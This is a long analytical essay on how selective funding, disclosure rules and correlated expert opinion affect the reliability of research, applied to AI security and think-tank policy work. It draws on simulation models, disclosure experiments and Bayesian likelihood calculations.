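Choosing a laboratory animal can have the same effect. Reutlinger's *What is Epistemically Wrong with Research Affected by Sponsorship Bias?* describes studies of low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical used in food and drink cans. Some industry-funded studies used a strain of rat already known to be insensitive to similar substances, and none of the studies using that strain found a significant effect. The strain doesn't explain the whole difference, because even when those studies are excluded, 94 of 98 government-funded studies found significant effects and none of the eight industry-funded ones did.

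The company in the model funds every researcher whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than 0.03, that is, everyone with a pᵢ(B) above 0.48. Funding adds F trials a round to a researcher's output, and Holman and Bruner compared F values of 0, 20 and 100. Average output starts at 75 trials a round, so 20 extra trials add about a quarter to that and 100 extra trials more than double it. Being funded does not change a researcher's method or directly affect their beliefs.

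As methods become more varied, fewer researchers end up choosing the better action, even without company funding. Funding of 20 lowers the number significantly, and funding of 100 lowers it further. This happens because funded researchers produce more data, which immediately sways their colleagues, and train more of the newcomers. If everyone uses the same method, the company cannot select researchers by method, so its funding does no harm.

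### Why neutral money can make things worse

Holman and Bruner added a public funder with no stake in the drug to their model, and the community became less accurate. The funder supports any researcher who runs more than 75 trials a round. Starting outputs are spread evenly between 50 and 100, so half of all researchers would pass this test without company money. The company's funding adds 20 trials for each researcher in the group it favours, so anyone in that group who starts above 55 passes, which is 90 percent of them. The public funder therefore gives that group a disproportionate share of its money, even though it applies the same test to everyone.

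When the neutral funder ignored the trials that the company had paid for, its grants made the community significantly more accurate.

Something like this probably happens outside the model. Many of the industry-funded heart researchers also had grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Holman's later review, *What, Me Worry?* (2021), cites a finding that moderate work with industry improves academics' reputations and their chances of winning public grants. Scholars of research policy generally regard such partnerships as beneficial. But they measure the benefit by paper counts and journal rank, and a field with the heart researchers' problem would do well on both.

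Ignoring company-funded work is also hard, because the neutral funder has to know which work companies funded. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* checked journal editors' CVs against public records. Only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in published funding declarations or lists of awards.

### A funder that has to learn whom to back

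The company in the 2017 model knows every researcher's success rate in advance, which no real funder could. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023), published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, drops that assumption. It simulates 100 scientists over 400 rounds. Their methods vary in how often they confirm the true hypothesis, with an average of 55 percent.

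The funder at first knows nothing about the scientists and keeps a running score for each one. The score rises when a funded study suits the funder and falls when it doesn't, and the funder learns nothing about scientists it hasn't funded. It makes half its choices at random so that it doesn't commit to a scientist who merely got a few convenient results early on.

Ignorance offered little protection. In many runs the company kept the scientists from agreeing on the truth, and when methods varied widely it could lead them to accept the false hypothesis. When a funder with no preference chose at random, every scientist came to believe the truth. With both funders active, agreement took longer and sometimes never came, but the company needed more varied methods in the field to succeed. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto suggest trying lotteries for research grants, though their model didn't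 include merit-based funding and so can't compare the two directly.

Part of the company's power comes from the model's assumptions. Only funded scientists produce results, so a company that is the sole funder controls all the evidence. Most real fields have some people on university salaries who can publish without a grant. But scientists in this model never change their methods, so choosing which studies happen is enough to create the bias, even without training newcomers.

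### Methods and newcomers in AI security

Security analysts also choose between methods that lean in different directions:

- In a war-game, players act as governments or commanders in a crisis. It can show how the crisis might escalate, but says little about how likely it is to begin.
- A forecast collects probabilities for future events, and the result depends heavily on whom the organisers ask.
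- A net assessment compares rivals' strengths and weaknesses over many years, so it treats AI as a contest from the outset.
- A threat scenario begins with a disaster and works back to the steps that could cause it. It can show that an attack is possible, but rarely that one is improbable.

These are all reasonable methods, and a funder can have good reasons to prefer one. A defence ministry that has to plan for wars will find war-games useful, and a philanthropist worried about catastrophes will want to know how one could happen. RAND's 2024 study of AI and biological attacks was reassuring and its 2025 study was more worrying, but the two differed in both their methods and the AI models they examined. A donor who always paid for one kind of study could bias a whole literature without changing what any researcher wrote.

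Newcomers learn their methods from supervisors at university centres, at RAND's graduate school, or as junior staff at think tanks. An institute with more money can hire more of them. In the model, a group has to produce more before it trains more people. With a fellowship it doesn't have to, because the funder pays for the newcomer directly and may also choose the host. A fellow who spends a year writing threat scenarios and then moves to a Senate office will probably ask for threat scenarios there, so fellowships can change what officials ask for as well as what researchers produce.

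### Two schools over five rounds

Suppose the field is split evenly between scenario writers, who work back from disasters, and testers, who run trials of what current AI systems help people do. Everyone produces 75 units of work a round on average. A donor then pays for 20 more from each scenario writer. Half the analysts leave each round, and newcomers join the two schools in proportion to their output. If x is the scenario writers' share of the field, their share in the next round is

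x′ = ½x + ½ × 95x / (95x + 75(1 − x)).

In the first round, the scenario writers produce 95 of every 170 units, or 56 percent. They attract 56 percent of the newcomers, and their share of the field rises to 53 percent.

The table extends the calculation by adding a neutral funder who pays for 50 more units from anyone producing over 75. If individual output varies as in Holman and Bruner's model, scenario writers then average 140 units and testers 100. If the neutral funder ignores work that the donor paid for, the averages are 120 and 100. In the last column, there is no neutral funder and the donor pays for 100 extra units.

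| Round | Donor adds 20 | Donor adds 20, neutral funder counts all work | Donor adds 20, neutral funder ignores donor-paid work | Donor adds 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 53% | 54% | 52% | 60% |
| 2 | 56% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| 3 | 59% | 62% | 57% | 76% |
| 4 | 62% | 66% | 59% | 82% |
| 5 | 64% | 70% | 61% | 87% |

Even the more careful neutral funder only slows the shift. These are averages, and luck matters more in a small field. With ten people in each school and one replaced at a time, one of the schools would eventually disappear by chance. Without a donor, each would be equally likely to survive. A donor who adds 20 units raises the scenario writers' chance of surviving to about 90 percent.

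### How well the model fits

Social media research has some of the features we would expect from the model. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* finds that, among 1,210 authors in leading journals, a tenth received 79 percent of technology companies' support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. It also finds that 21 percent of authors had company ties they should have disclosed, compared with 34 percent of academic editors and almost all authors with six or more papers in these journals. However, the companies may have approached people who were already prominent. To find out, someone would have to check whether the funding or the prominence came first.

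The model does not require the funder to be a company. The funding rule depends only on which way a method's results tend to lean, so a ministry or philanthropy that followed the same rule would have the same effect, however good its motives. A donor who believes that AI is dangerous may regard the methods that find danger as the sound ones. Funding them for that reason is still selection, though the donor may not notice it.

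AI security differs from Holman and Bruner's model in ways that should weaken the effect of selective funding. The researchers in the model take one another's data at face value, while security analysts argue about methods and ignore work they distrust. The model also has only one interested funder, whereas Nvidia and Anthropic want different things from export controls. Two funders who backed opposing schools equally would leave the balance between those schools unchanged, but they would not help a third school that suited neither of them.

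The effect of weak feedback is harder to assess. The model's researchers see dozens of results a round, while a specialist in crises between nuclear powers may see one in a decade. Extra reports should therefore change fewer minds than extra drug trials do, so more of the bias would come through the training of newcomers. But a mistake could also last longer. The heart trial discredited two drugs in ten months with about 1,500 patients, and satellites eventually settled the dispute over the missile gap, while many questions about AI and war have no comparable test.

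Funders can also choose which results to publicise. James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner argue in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) that when results vary by chance, even an honest field will produce some misleading ones, which a company can then publicise. It can get more of them by funding methods that tend to produce them. In AI policy, a donor could pay for ten honest war-games and then hold a briefing in Congress on the most frightening one.

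### The case that donors correct a neglect

The model's funder does harm because it backs the worse method. If a donor had given the same money to Lown's group, the same process would have spread the better method. In the worked example, if only a tenth of the field used the better method, a donor who added 100 units to each of those researchers' output would raise their share to 52 percent in five rounds.

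AI-risk funders see themselves in roughly this position. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) calls efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded". The head of its AI governance team writes in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that perhaps most of the useful activities have no significant project behind them. Examples include technology to verify international AI treaties, ways for companies and countries to de-escalate a crisis, and policy work in neglected countries. Arms makers and chip makers have little reason to fund any of this, so here philanthropy widens the range of questions researchers study.

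Coefficient also selects more actively than the funder in the model, which can only choose among existing researchers. It sometimes designs a project, headhunts a founder and persuades that person to accept its funding. The project is then reshaped around the founder's strengths and strategic views, which gives the founder real influence, but Coefficient has already chosen the person whose views will shape it.

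The argument from neglect was stronger when money was scarce. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient's staff report that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, and that very few advisers are available to vet the projects. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, a smaller grantmaker also expects a lot of new money and plans to build the field's capacity to absorb it. Particular questions may still be neglected, but a few advisers' opinions about which methods are sound will affect far more work than before.

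It is also hard to know when neglect has ended. Holman quotes the philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín, who doubts that there is a correct research agenda, though Holman adds that some agendas, such as the tobacco industry's, may be objectively harmful. In the worked example, the favoured school keeps growing past 52 percent for as long as the donor favours it, so a donor who wants to correct an imbalance needs some idea of when to stop.

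The drug companies dropped Winkle once he found that their products could kill. His experience suggests that we can recognise a donor who wants to correct the neglect of a danger by whether it keeps funding an analyst who has begun to doubt that danger. Open Philanthropy made further gifts to RAND after the reassuring 2024 study, which counts in its favour. But RAND's president decided how to spend those gifts, and we can infer little from them about how a sceptic applying alone for a grant would fare.

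## Whether disclosure and funding rules protect independence

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that lawmakers and professional bodies almost always respond to a conflict of interest by requiring people to disclose it. Think tanks that publish donor lists take the same approach. But disclosure helps readers only if they can judge how far the money has biased the advice and correct for it, and if the disclosure does no harm of its own. Researchers have tested these conditions, mostly in studies involving coins, houses and drugs, and the results are less encouraging than the popularity of disclosure suggests.

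### Advisers who disclose

In the best-known experiment on disclosure, reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators of the value of coins in six jars. Advisers examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators read one adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds and guessed its value, earning more the closer they came. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. In the other two, advisers earned more when the guess was too high, and in one of these groups a note under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser was paid.

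| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from a high guess, undisclosed | Adviser gains from a high guess, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $3.30 more than they privately believed, and those with a disclosed one about $7.10 more. Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, or may feel less guilty because the listener has been warned. Estimators who knew about the conflict relied on the advice less, but the gap between their guesses and the advice grew by only about $2.50, while the advice itself went up by $4.

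The students generally undervalued the jars, which held $18.16 on average, so inflated advice sometimes pushed a guess towards the truth. Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a second experiment that avoids this flaw, in which 261 people advised on or estimated the sale prices of Pittsburgh houses. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, and the advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly, but disclosure affected earnings in much the same way as before.

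Even an explicit warning about a source's motives can fail to stop the source from influencing people. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people live in the United States, after showing them a figure 50 percent too high or too low. Some students read that the figure came from somebody who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Others read a vague warning that the source might have a motive, or read that the figure was random. The students' answers shifted towards the figure, and the type of warning made no significant difference.

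Other experimenters have found that disclosure makes advisers more honest. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. In one, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and later feedback often exposed false suggestions. In another, any listener who chose to punish bad advice could do so with certainty.

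Cain is defending his own results, but his argument fits AI security rather well. If an analyst predicts that chip controls will slow China's army, nobody can show a month later that the analyst knew the prediction was wrong. But a think-tank analyst has a reputation to protect, unlike the anonymous students in these experiments, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a real institute.

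### Readers who learn who paid

In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School and his colleagues tested how physicians interpret research. Of the 503 physicians they contacted, 269 responded. Each respondent received short summaries of studies of three invented drugs. The studies had strong, middling or weak methods. Each summary listed no funder, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or a drug company for which the lead author was also a consultant.

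Physicians were about twice as likely to give a higher score to an NIH-funded study as to an industry-funded one, according to Scientific American's *Can the Source of Funding for Medical Research Affect the Results?*. This held for the study's rigour, their confidence in its results and their willingness to prescribe the drug. The methods mattered more than the funder, as physicians were nearly eight times as likely to give a higher score for rigour to a study with strong methods as to one with weak methods.

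Physicians in the experiment may have trusted NIH-funded studies more than industry-funded ones partly because NIH grants are hard to win. But The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* notes that they also trusted industry-funded studies less than studies with no named funder. Jeffrey Drazen, who edited the journal that published the experiment, objected that readers should judge a trial by its design and data, regardless of who paid for it. He had a point, because the physicians placed less trust in industry-funded studies even when the studies were good.

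Two European experiments found no clear effect of disclosure on doctors' confidence in research. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, took abstracts from 75 industry-funded trials and gave one to each of 354 French general practitioners, who rated their confidence in its conclusions from 0 to 10. Compared with doctors who saw no funding information, those who saw the funder's name were 0.2 points more confident, and those who also saw the authors' financial ties were 0.4 points less confident. Both differences could easily be chance, though the study was too small to rule out a modest drop in confidence. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised study, also found that naming industry funding didn't change how reliable Dutch psychiatrists considered results about an invented drug.

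The French doctors each read a single abstract and didn't know other versions existed. The American physicians each read three with different funding statements, which may have drawn their attention to the funding. An official reading one think-tank report is probably in a position closer to that of the French doctors.

Economists and the general public reacted more strongly to conflicts of interest in a survey by Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*. The survey went to about 15,000 academic economists and a representative sample of 1,500 American adults. Among the economists, 18 percent of a leading group and 8 percent of the rest replied. Participants read a finding, said how much they believed it, and then learned about a conflict of interest. Their trust fell by 28 percent on average. That figure is approximate because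 participants chose phrases such as "somewhat", which the researchers converted into percentages. Participants also knew that the survey was about conflicts of interest.

Trust in a paper fell by 52 percent if a company that supplied the data kept the right to review it, but rose by 12 percent if the company waived that right. A think tank that keeps full control of its text therefore has a good reason to say so in the report. Economists were also more forgiving of conflicts in their own specialty. When a study of a trading strategy was written by someone who had received $1 million in consulting fees, trust fell by 36 percent among economists who study competition between firms, but by only 15 percent among financial economists. AI analysts may be just as forgiving of funders they share.

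Outside surveys, readers also react to disclosed conflicts, though less strongly. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* reports that other researchers cited an author's earlier work less after a medical journal's new policy made that author disclose a conflict. Barrios and colleagues report that disclosure also made an article 7 to 16.5 percent less likely to appear on a list of recommended research for family doctors.

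Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how naming the funder affects the credibility of a think-tank report or an AI policy paper. The nearest is a Canadian study in which the political scientist Carey Doberstein showed government policy analysts the same reports under different authors' names. According to UBC Okanagan's *Do think tanks matter?* (2016), a report by the Fraser Institute, a think tank, gained a lot of credibility when analysts believed an academic had written it, while a university economist's report lost credibility under a think tank's name. The analysts already discounted think tanks heavily without knowing who had paid for the work, so it is hard to guess how much a funder's name would add to that discount.

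### When the disclosure is missing

All these experiments supplied an honest disclosure, but in practice researchers often don't provide one. *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* checked the declarations of American physicians who had published on a surgical implant against a public database of company payments. Of the 149 who had received more than $100, only 28 declared a conflict of interest, and 101 stated that they had none. Many of the payments were small. No comparable database covers think-tank analysts, so readers must rely on what analysts and their institutes choose to report.

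*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article that called for strong evidence before far-reaching rules, did not mention five of its authors' company ties. Casper and colleagues identify one of the five as Meta's vice-president of AI research and the others as co-founders of AI or data companies, including World Labs, Together AI and Databricks.

Casper and his colleagues say the article failed to meet ethical standards for research and describe the ties as "conveniently hidden". They were arguing against the article's main claim, so they had a reason to press the point. "Hidden" is a bit strong, since several of these people were well known for their company roles. The article also called for testing AI systems and reporting incidents, which companies don't always welcome. But a congressional aide may not know who founded Databricks, and listing the ties would have taken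 a line or two.

The note added in October 2024 named neither the authors nor the companies. Readers therefore learned that a conflict might exist but couldn't judge the direction of any bias, much like the students who got the vague warning in Cain and Moore's experiment. The seventeen authors don't appear to have answered the criticism publicly.

### Compulsory disclosure and its critics

North American think tanks disclose their funding less often than those in most other regions. In a survey by the network On Think Tanks, 35 percent of North American respondents disclosed their funding sources, compared with 67 percent in Asia and 58 percent in Africa (*Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?*, 2025). American lobbyists, foreign agents and universities have to report some of their clients and contracts. An opinion article in The Hill complained that think tanks don't have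 to, and quoted the political scientist Daniel Drezner's view that this makes funding them potentially as valuable as lobbying.

The Quincy Institute's *Restoring Trust in the Think Tank Sector* asked think tanks to publish their donors, identify possible conflicts in their work and comply with the law on registering as foreign agents. The institute also wants the law to compel disclosure. Its magazine, Responsible Statecraft, welcomed the Fighting Foreign Influence Act, introduced in the House in 2022, as one of several "long-overdue solutions". The bill would have made think tanks and other tax-exempt organisations report large gifts from foreign governments and political parties. It would have covered money for AI research from the United Arab Emirates, but not from Nvidia, Northrop Grumman or Open Philanthropy.

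Donors' right to privacy would be an obstacle to a broader law. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list, because its members faced reprisals. In 2021 the court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state's attorney general the names of their major donors, even though the state had promised to keep the names confidential. A law that made every think tank publish its donors' names would probably face the same challenge. A law that covered only donations from governments and military contractors might be more likely to survive, since a foreign ministry has a weaker claim to privacy than a private citizen.

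Disclosure could also expose donors to reprisals. The Pentagon's 2026 memorandum on officers' fellowships favoured institutions that rarely criticise the department in public. A company with Pentagon contracts might stop supporting a critical think tank that had to name its donors. Compulsory disclosure could then increase filtering by driving away donors who were willing to pay for unwelcome work.

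Critics also fear that readers will dismiss sound research because of who paid for it. Michael Hartmann, who spent almost 20 years at the conservative Bradley Foundation, took a middle position on a Quincy Institute panel, published as *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025). He called a report's funding "relevant but not dispositive", meaning that readers should consider it but that it doesn't settle whether the report is right.

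Hartmann also said that foundations usually ask applicants who else funds them. His colleagues were reassured to see another foundation on the list, though they occasionally treated it as a warning sign. Donors who reassure one another will tend to back the same institutes, much as the neutral funder in Holman and Bruner's model came to favour researchers whom the company already paid. The practice at least weakens the case for secrecy, since foundations expect to see information that many think tanks withhold from their readers.

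### What the institutes' own rules can stop

Institutes have other protections besides disclosure. The table gives a rough judgement of how each would affect the three channels of influence.

| Rule | Censorship | Self-censorship | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute controls the text | Stops most of it | Little effect | No effect |
| Register of staff interests | No effect | Little effect | No effect |
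| Conflict rules for federal research centres | Little effect | Some help from long agreements | No effect |
| Gifts left to a president's discretion | Makes it harder | Some help | President chooses the projects |
| Publishing all donors | May deter it | May deter it | Reveals part of it |
| Refusing interested money | Stops it from those payers | Reduces it | Stops it from those payers |
| Many small donors | Makes it harder | Some help | Helps if the donors disagree |
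| Outside peer review | May notice a gap | May notice a gap | No effect |

CSET requires staff to tell their managers about outside jobs, relationships and interests that overlap with their work. It keeps an internal register of these, reviews it twice a year and whenever a project starts, and can take someone off a project. This is a sensible way to deal with an analyst who owns Nvidia shares, but it doesn't address CSET's dependence on one funder, Open Philanthropy. CSET's donor list names Open Philanthropy but doesn't show how much it gave, because the top band starts at $10 million, about a tenth of the actual amount.

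The US rules for federally funded research centres mainly protect the government from a centre's conflicts of interest. They generally stop a centre from competing with private firms for ordinary federal contracts, so that it doesn't gain from its own advice. RAND had this kind of conflict when it was part of an aircraft maker. The agreements can run for up to five years, which gives analysts some security if they report bad news, but the sponsor reviews the centre before renewing. The sponsor also approves the work in advance. This filtering is deliberate, and it is reasonable for a centre whose job is to answer the sponsor's questions, as long as readers don't treat its output as a survey of all the questions worth asking.

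When a think tank's president can decide how to spend a gift, as with Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND, the donor is less able to veto individual studies than it is with project grants, because it may not know about them in advance. At the Quincy Institute's panel, Estefanía Terán Valdez of On Think Tanks presented a survey of 297 think tanks in 95 countries. She argued that how donors provide money affects a think tank's autonomy more than who provides it, and that short project grants restrict its research agenda even when they come from several donors. But a donor that chooses which president to fund based on past work has already excluded much of the research it might have vetoed.

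The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), known for its figures on military spending and the arms trade, publishes a list of its funders. Its main funder is the Swedish government, which gives it a large annual grant. Readers of its work on European security can therefore take into account that Sweden joined NATO in 2024, but they have to work out for themselves what difference that makes, if any.

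Refusing money protects independence more than disclosing it does. Nuclear Knowledges, the Paris research programme that Pelopidas founded, turns down money from makers of nuclear weapons, the defence ministries of nuclear-armed states (including France's) and campaigners for disarmament. Including the campaigners matters because many institutes find it easy to turn down money from people they disagree with. An equally strict AI programme would have to refuse money from AI companies, arms makers, defence ministries and AI-risk philanthropies, leaving it with universities, research councils and perhaps an endowment. The European Research Council has supported Nuclear Knowledges, but there isn't enough such money for every institute to follow the programme's example.

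A think tank with many small donors loses less money if it offends one of them. Most think tanks in Terán Valdez's survey get 30 percent or less of their money from any single donor, though a fifth get 80 percent or more from one. But adding donors doesn't reduce filtering if they all want the same thing. Hundreds of people who give $50 each because they fear AI may be less willing to pay for a reassuring report than one foundation with a professional staff.

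Peer reviewers can catch errors and overstated conclusions, and a good one may notice that a report on chip exports barely mentions the company that paid for it. But they can't review a study that nobody funded, and in a small field they may depend on the same donors as the author.

Kesselheim and his colleagues concluded that disclosure was important but that medicine needed more fundamental changes, including openness about how researchers had planned each trial. Think tanks could do something similar by publishing the question, method and funder of every commissioned study when it begins. Cancelled projects would then remain on the public record, and outsiders could tally the questions each donor pays for.

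Most existing rules protect texts that a funder has already agreed to support. They work best against censorship, which the interviews with nuclear analysts suggest is rare, but hardly affect filtering, which Egeland and Pelopidas consider the most important channel.

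## How much weight a funded conclusion deserves

Because the existing rules don't address most filtering, an official who reads a funded report must still decide how much to believe it. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) listed five kinds of evidence that a non-expert can use when experts disagree: the arguments on each side, the number of other experts who agree, third parties' ratings of the experts (including their credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Funding most obviously affects the experts' interests, but it also changes how much the number of experts who agree should count as evidence.

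### What one report is worth

The likelihood ratio is the standard measure of how strongly a report supports a claim. It is the probability of getting the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds you gave the claim beforehand by this ratio gives the updated odds.

Suppose an analyst studies whether a rival's AI could shut down a country's power grid. As an illustration, say the analyst has an 80 percent chance of reporting a threat if it is real and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. Such a report is then four times as likely when the threat is real. An official who thought the threat 10 percent likely before reading the report, which is odds of 1 to 9, should move to odds of 4 to 9, or about 31 percent.

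Now suppose that a funder gains from alarm, and that there is a 0.3 chance the report would announce a threat regardless of the facts. The ratio becomes

(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.86 / 0.44 ≈ 1.95.

The official should now raise their estimate only from 10 to 18 percent. The 0.3 can represent censorship, self-censorship or filtering, so the analyst may be sincere.

Nobody has measured the chance that funding turns an unfavourable conclusion into a favourable one in AI security research, but drug research gives some idea of its size. In the Cochrane review, 64 percent of company-funded studies were favourable, compared with 50 percent of others, which implies a chance of 0.28. Goldman cites a study of cancer drugs in which 38 percent of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of company-funded ones. That implies a chance of 0.87, which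 would reduce a ratio of 4 to about 1.1. Both calculations assume that the drugs companies test are no better than those other funders test, so they probably overstate the bias.

Doubt about a source also limits how much its skill can help. If there is a 0.3 chance that an analyst would report a conclusion whether or not it was true, even one who otherwise never makes a mistake can't push the likelihood ratio above 1 / 0.3, or 3.3. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, gives a similar example in which someone draws a ball from a box and reports its colour, but lies whenever a die shows six. Seeing a white ball yourself would give a ratio of about 13, while hearing that it was white gives about 4. The same work points out that this kind of doubt weakens several smaller, independent pieces of evidence much less than it weakens one very strong piece.

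A report against the funder's interest keeps its full weight. If the analyst with the alarmist funder finds no threat, the funder's influence can't have produced that finding. The probability of the finding is 0.7 × 0.8 if there is no threat and 0.7 × 0.2 if there is one. It is therefore four times as likely if there is no threat, and the official should lower the estimated probability of a threat from 10 percent to just under 3 percent. American courts reason in a similar way when they admit some second-hand statements because the speaker probably wouldn't have made them unless they were true.

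Weighing a conclusion by its funder's interest only works if the reader has identified that interest correctly, which is hard with a result like RAND's reassuring 2024 study of biological attacks. An institute may also publish a mild criticism of a donor to look independent, or leave an unwelcome report unpublished. If a reader knows that an institute began a study for an alarmist funder and then published nothing, that is some evidence that the threat is small.

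### Five reports that agree

If five analysts report the threat and their reports are linked only by whether it is real, their likelihood ratios multiply to 4⁵ = 1,024. If each analyst has a separate funder, and each funder has an independent 0.3 chance of producing the report whether or not the threat is real, the combined likelihood ratio is 1.95⁵, or about 28.5, which is still strong evidence.

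The result is very different if one shared cause, such as a common donor or a flawed dataset, would make all five report a threat regardless. The ratio is then

(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8⁵) / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2⁵) ≈ 1.76,

which is less than a single report is worth. The table shows how the totals depend on the chance of a report regardless.

| Chance of a report regardless | One report | Five reports, separate causes | Five reports, one shared cause |
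|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 850 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 215 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.95 | 28.5 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 7.6 | 1.3 |

Even a 1 percent chance of a shared cause reduces the strength of the evidence from 1,024 to 32. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in archaeological evidence, legal evidence and the prime-number tests used in cryptography. Surprisingly small chances of a systemic failure made high confidence very hard to reach, and beyond some point further agreement lowered it.

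Further agreement can lower confidence that the threat is real. Analysts who are right 80 percent of the time should sometimes disagree, so as unanimous reports accumulate, a shared cause explains them better than the threat does. In the example with a 0.3 chance of a shared cause, two agreeing reports give a likelihood ratio of 2.3 in favor of the threat, three give 2.2 and ten give only 1.25.

A dissenter can therefore make the majority more believable. If four analysts report the threat and one doesn't, the shared cause can't have been at work, and the ratio is 4³ = 64. A four-to-one split is therefore about 36 times stronger as evidence than unanimity. Real influence is rarely all-or-nothing, and a donor may sway three institutes out of five. But an official who hears the same conclusion from every institute in a small field should at least ask whether any of them was in a position to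 disagree.

### Copies, followers and shared methods

Analysts can also agree because they follow one another. Goldman splits the ratio for two experts, X and Y, who both believe a claim H:

Pr(X and Y | H) / Pr(X and Y | not H) = [Pr(X | H) / Pr(X | not H)] × [Pr(Y | X, H) / Pr(Y | X, not H)].

The second bracket measures what Y adds. If Y is as likely to follow X when H is false as when H is true, the bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing. This holds whether Y follows X always or only 40 percent of the time. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y adds something by gathering separate evidence, or by checking X's argument for flaws X missed and agreeing only if the argument holds up.

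In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) rejects this principle and gives a qualified defence of counting experts. Alves and Posselt explain his argument in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. People who repeat a weather forecaster may be bad at forecasting but good at choosing forecasters, in which case their trust is evidence that the forecaster is reliable. The same could be true of a think tank that repeats another's estimate of Chinese chip production because it knows who does careful work.

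Coady's point is a good one when followers choose freely. It is weaker when one donor supports both institutes, since the second may cite the first because they share a grant, a conference and a circle of friends. Under the test in Barnett's *Belief Dependence*, two matching opinions are worth only one if learning the first would have let you predict the second with certainty. A follower who might have picked someone else therefore adds at least some weight.

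Barnett also shows that people's judgments can fail to be independent even when nobody copies anyone. He imagines one person who tells the sex of chickens by their head movements and millions who tell it by their strut. Both methods are 90 percent reliable, and nobody misapplies them. If the one person says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should consider both answers equally likely, because the millions are all reporting the result of one method. A hundred threat scenarios that start from the same assumptions about AI have a similar weakness, though analysts apply their methods less mechanically than Barnett's chicken-sexers.

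When analysts share the same evidence, adding more of them can improve the accuracy of the majority view only so far, even if all are competent and honest. Dietrich and Spiekermann divide problems into easy ones, where the available evidence points towards the truth, and hard ones, where it misleads. Suppose that four problems in five are easy, and that each analyst is right 80 percent of the time on easy problems and 20 percent of the time on hard ones. One analyst is then right 68 percent of the time, and the majority view among five is right 77 percent of the time. Among a million analysts, the majority view would still be right only 80 percent of the time, because it would be wrong on nearly every hard problem. If most problems were hard, adding analysts would make the majority view less accurate.

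The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) similarly concludes that larger groups in general may well be more reliable, but that the idea of huge groups being infallible is untenable. It adds that voters share evidence, concepts and methods even when their ballots are secret, much as the two institutes in the submarine example shared their sea-trial data.

### The effective number of experts

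Many security questions call for a number instead of a yes or no, such as how many advanced chips a country can make in a year. For these, Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If n experts are equally accurate and the correlation between the errors of any two is r, the effective number is

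n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth 10 / 2.8, or about 3.6, independent experts. At a correlation of 0.5 they are worth 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, and an eleventh expert would add less than a fiftieth of an independent one. If the correlation is r, the effective number can never exceed 1/r, so at 0.5 no group is worth more than two independent experts. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call it surprising how little an extra expert usually adds.

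High correlations between experts are common. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite values of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. When 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages, the average correlation was 0.60, which would make the group worth about 1.6 independent forecasters. That probably understates the group's worth, because the 0.60 includes correlation that arose from their forecasts moving towards the right answer.

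Shared funding is only one reason experts' conclusions correlate. In Broomell and Budescu's model, experts combine pieces of information into an estimate, and the correlation between their estimates depends most on how closely those pieces are related. Analysts of Chinese AI with separate funders may all rely on the same company announcements and the same few translated documents. Careless experts' estimates also correlate less in this model, because random mistakes differ from person to person, so disagreement alone doesn't show that a group is worth consulting.

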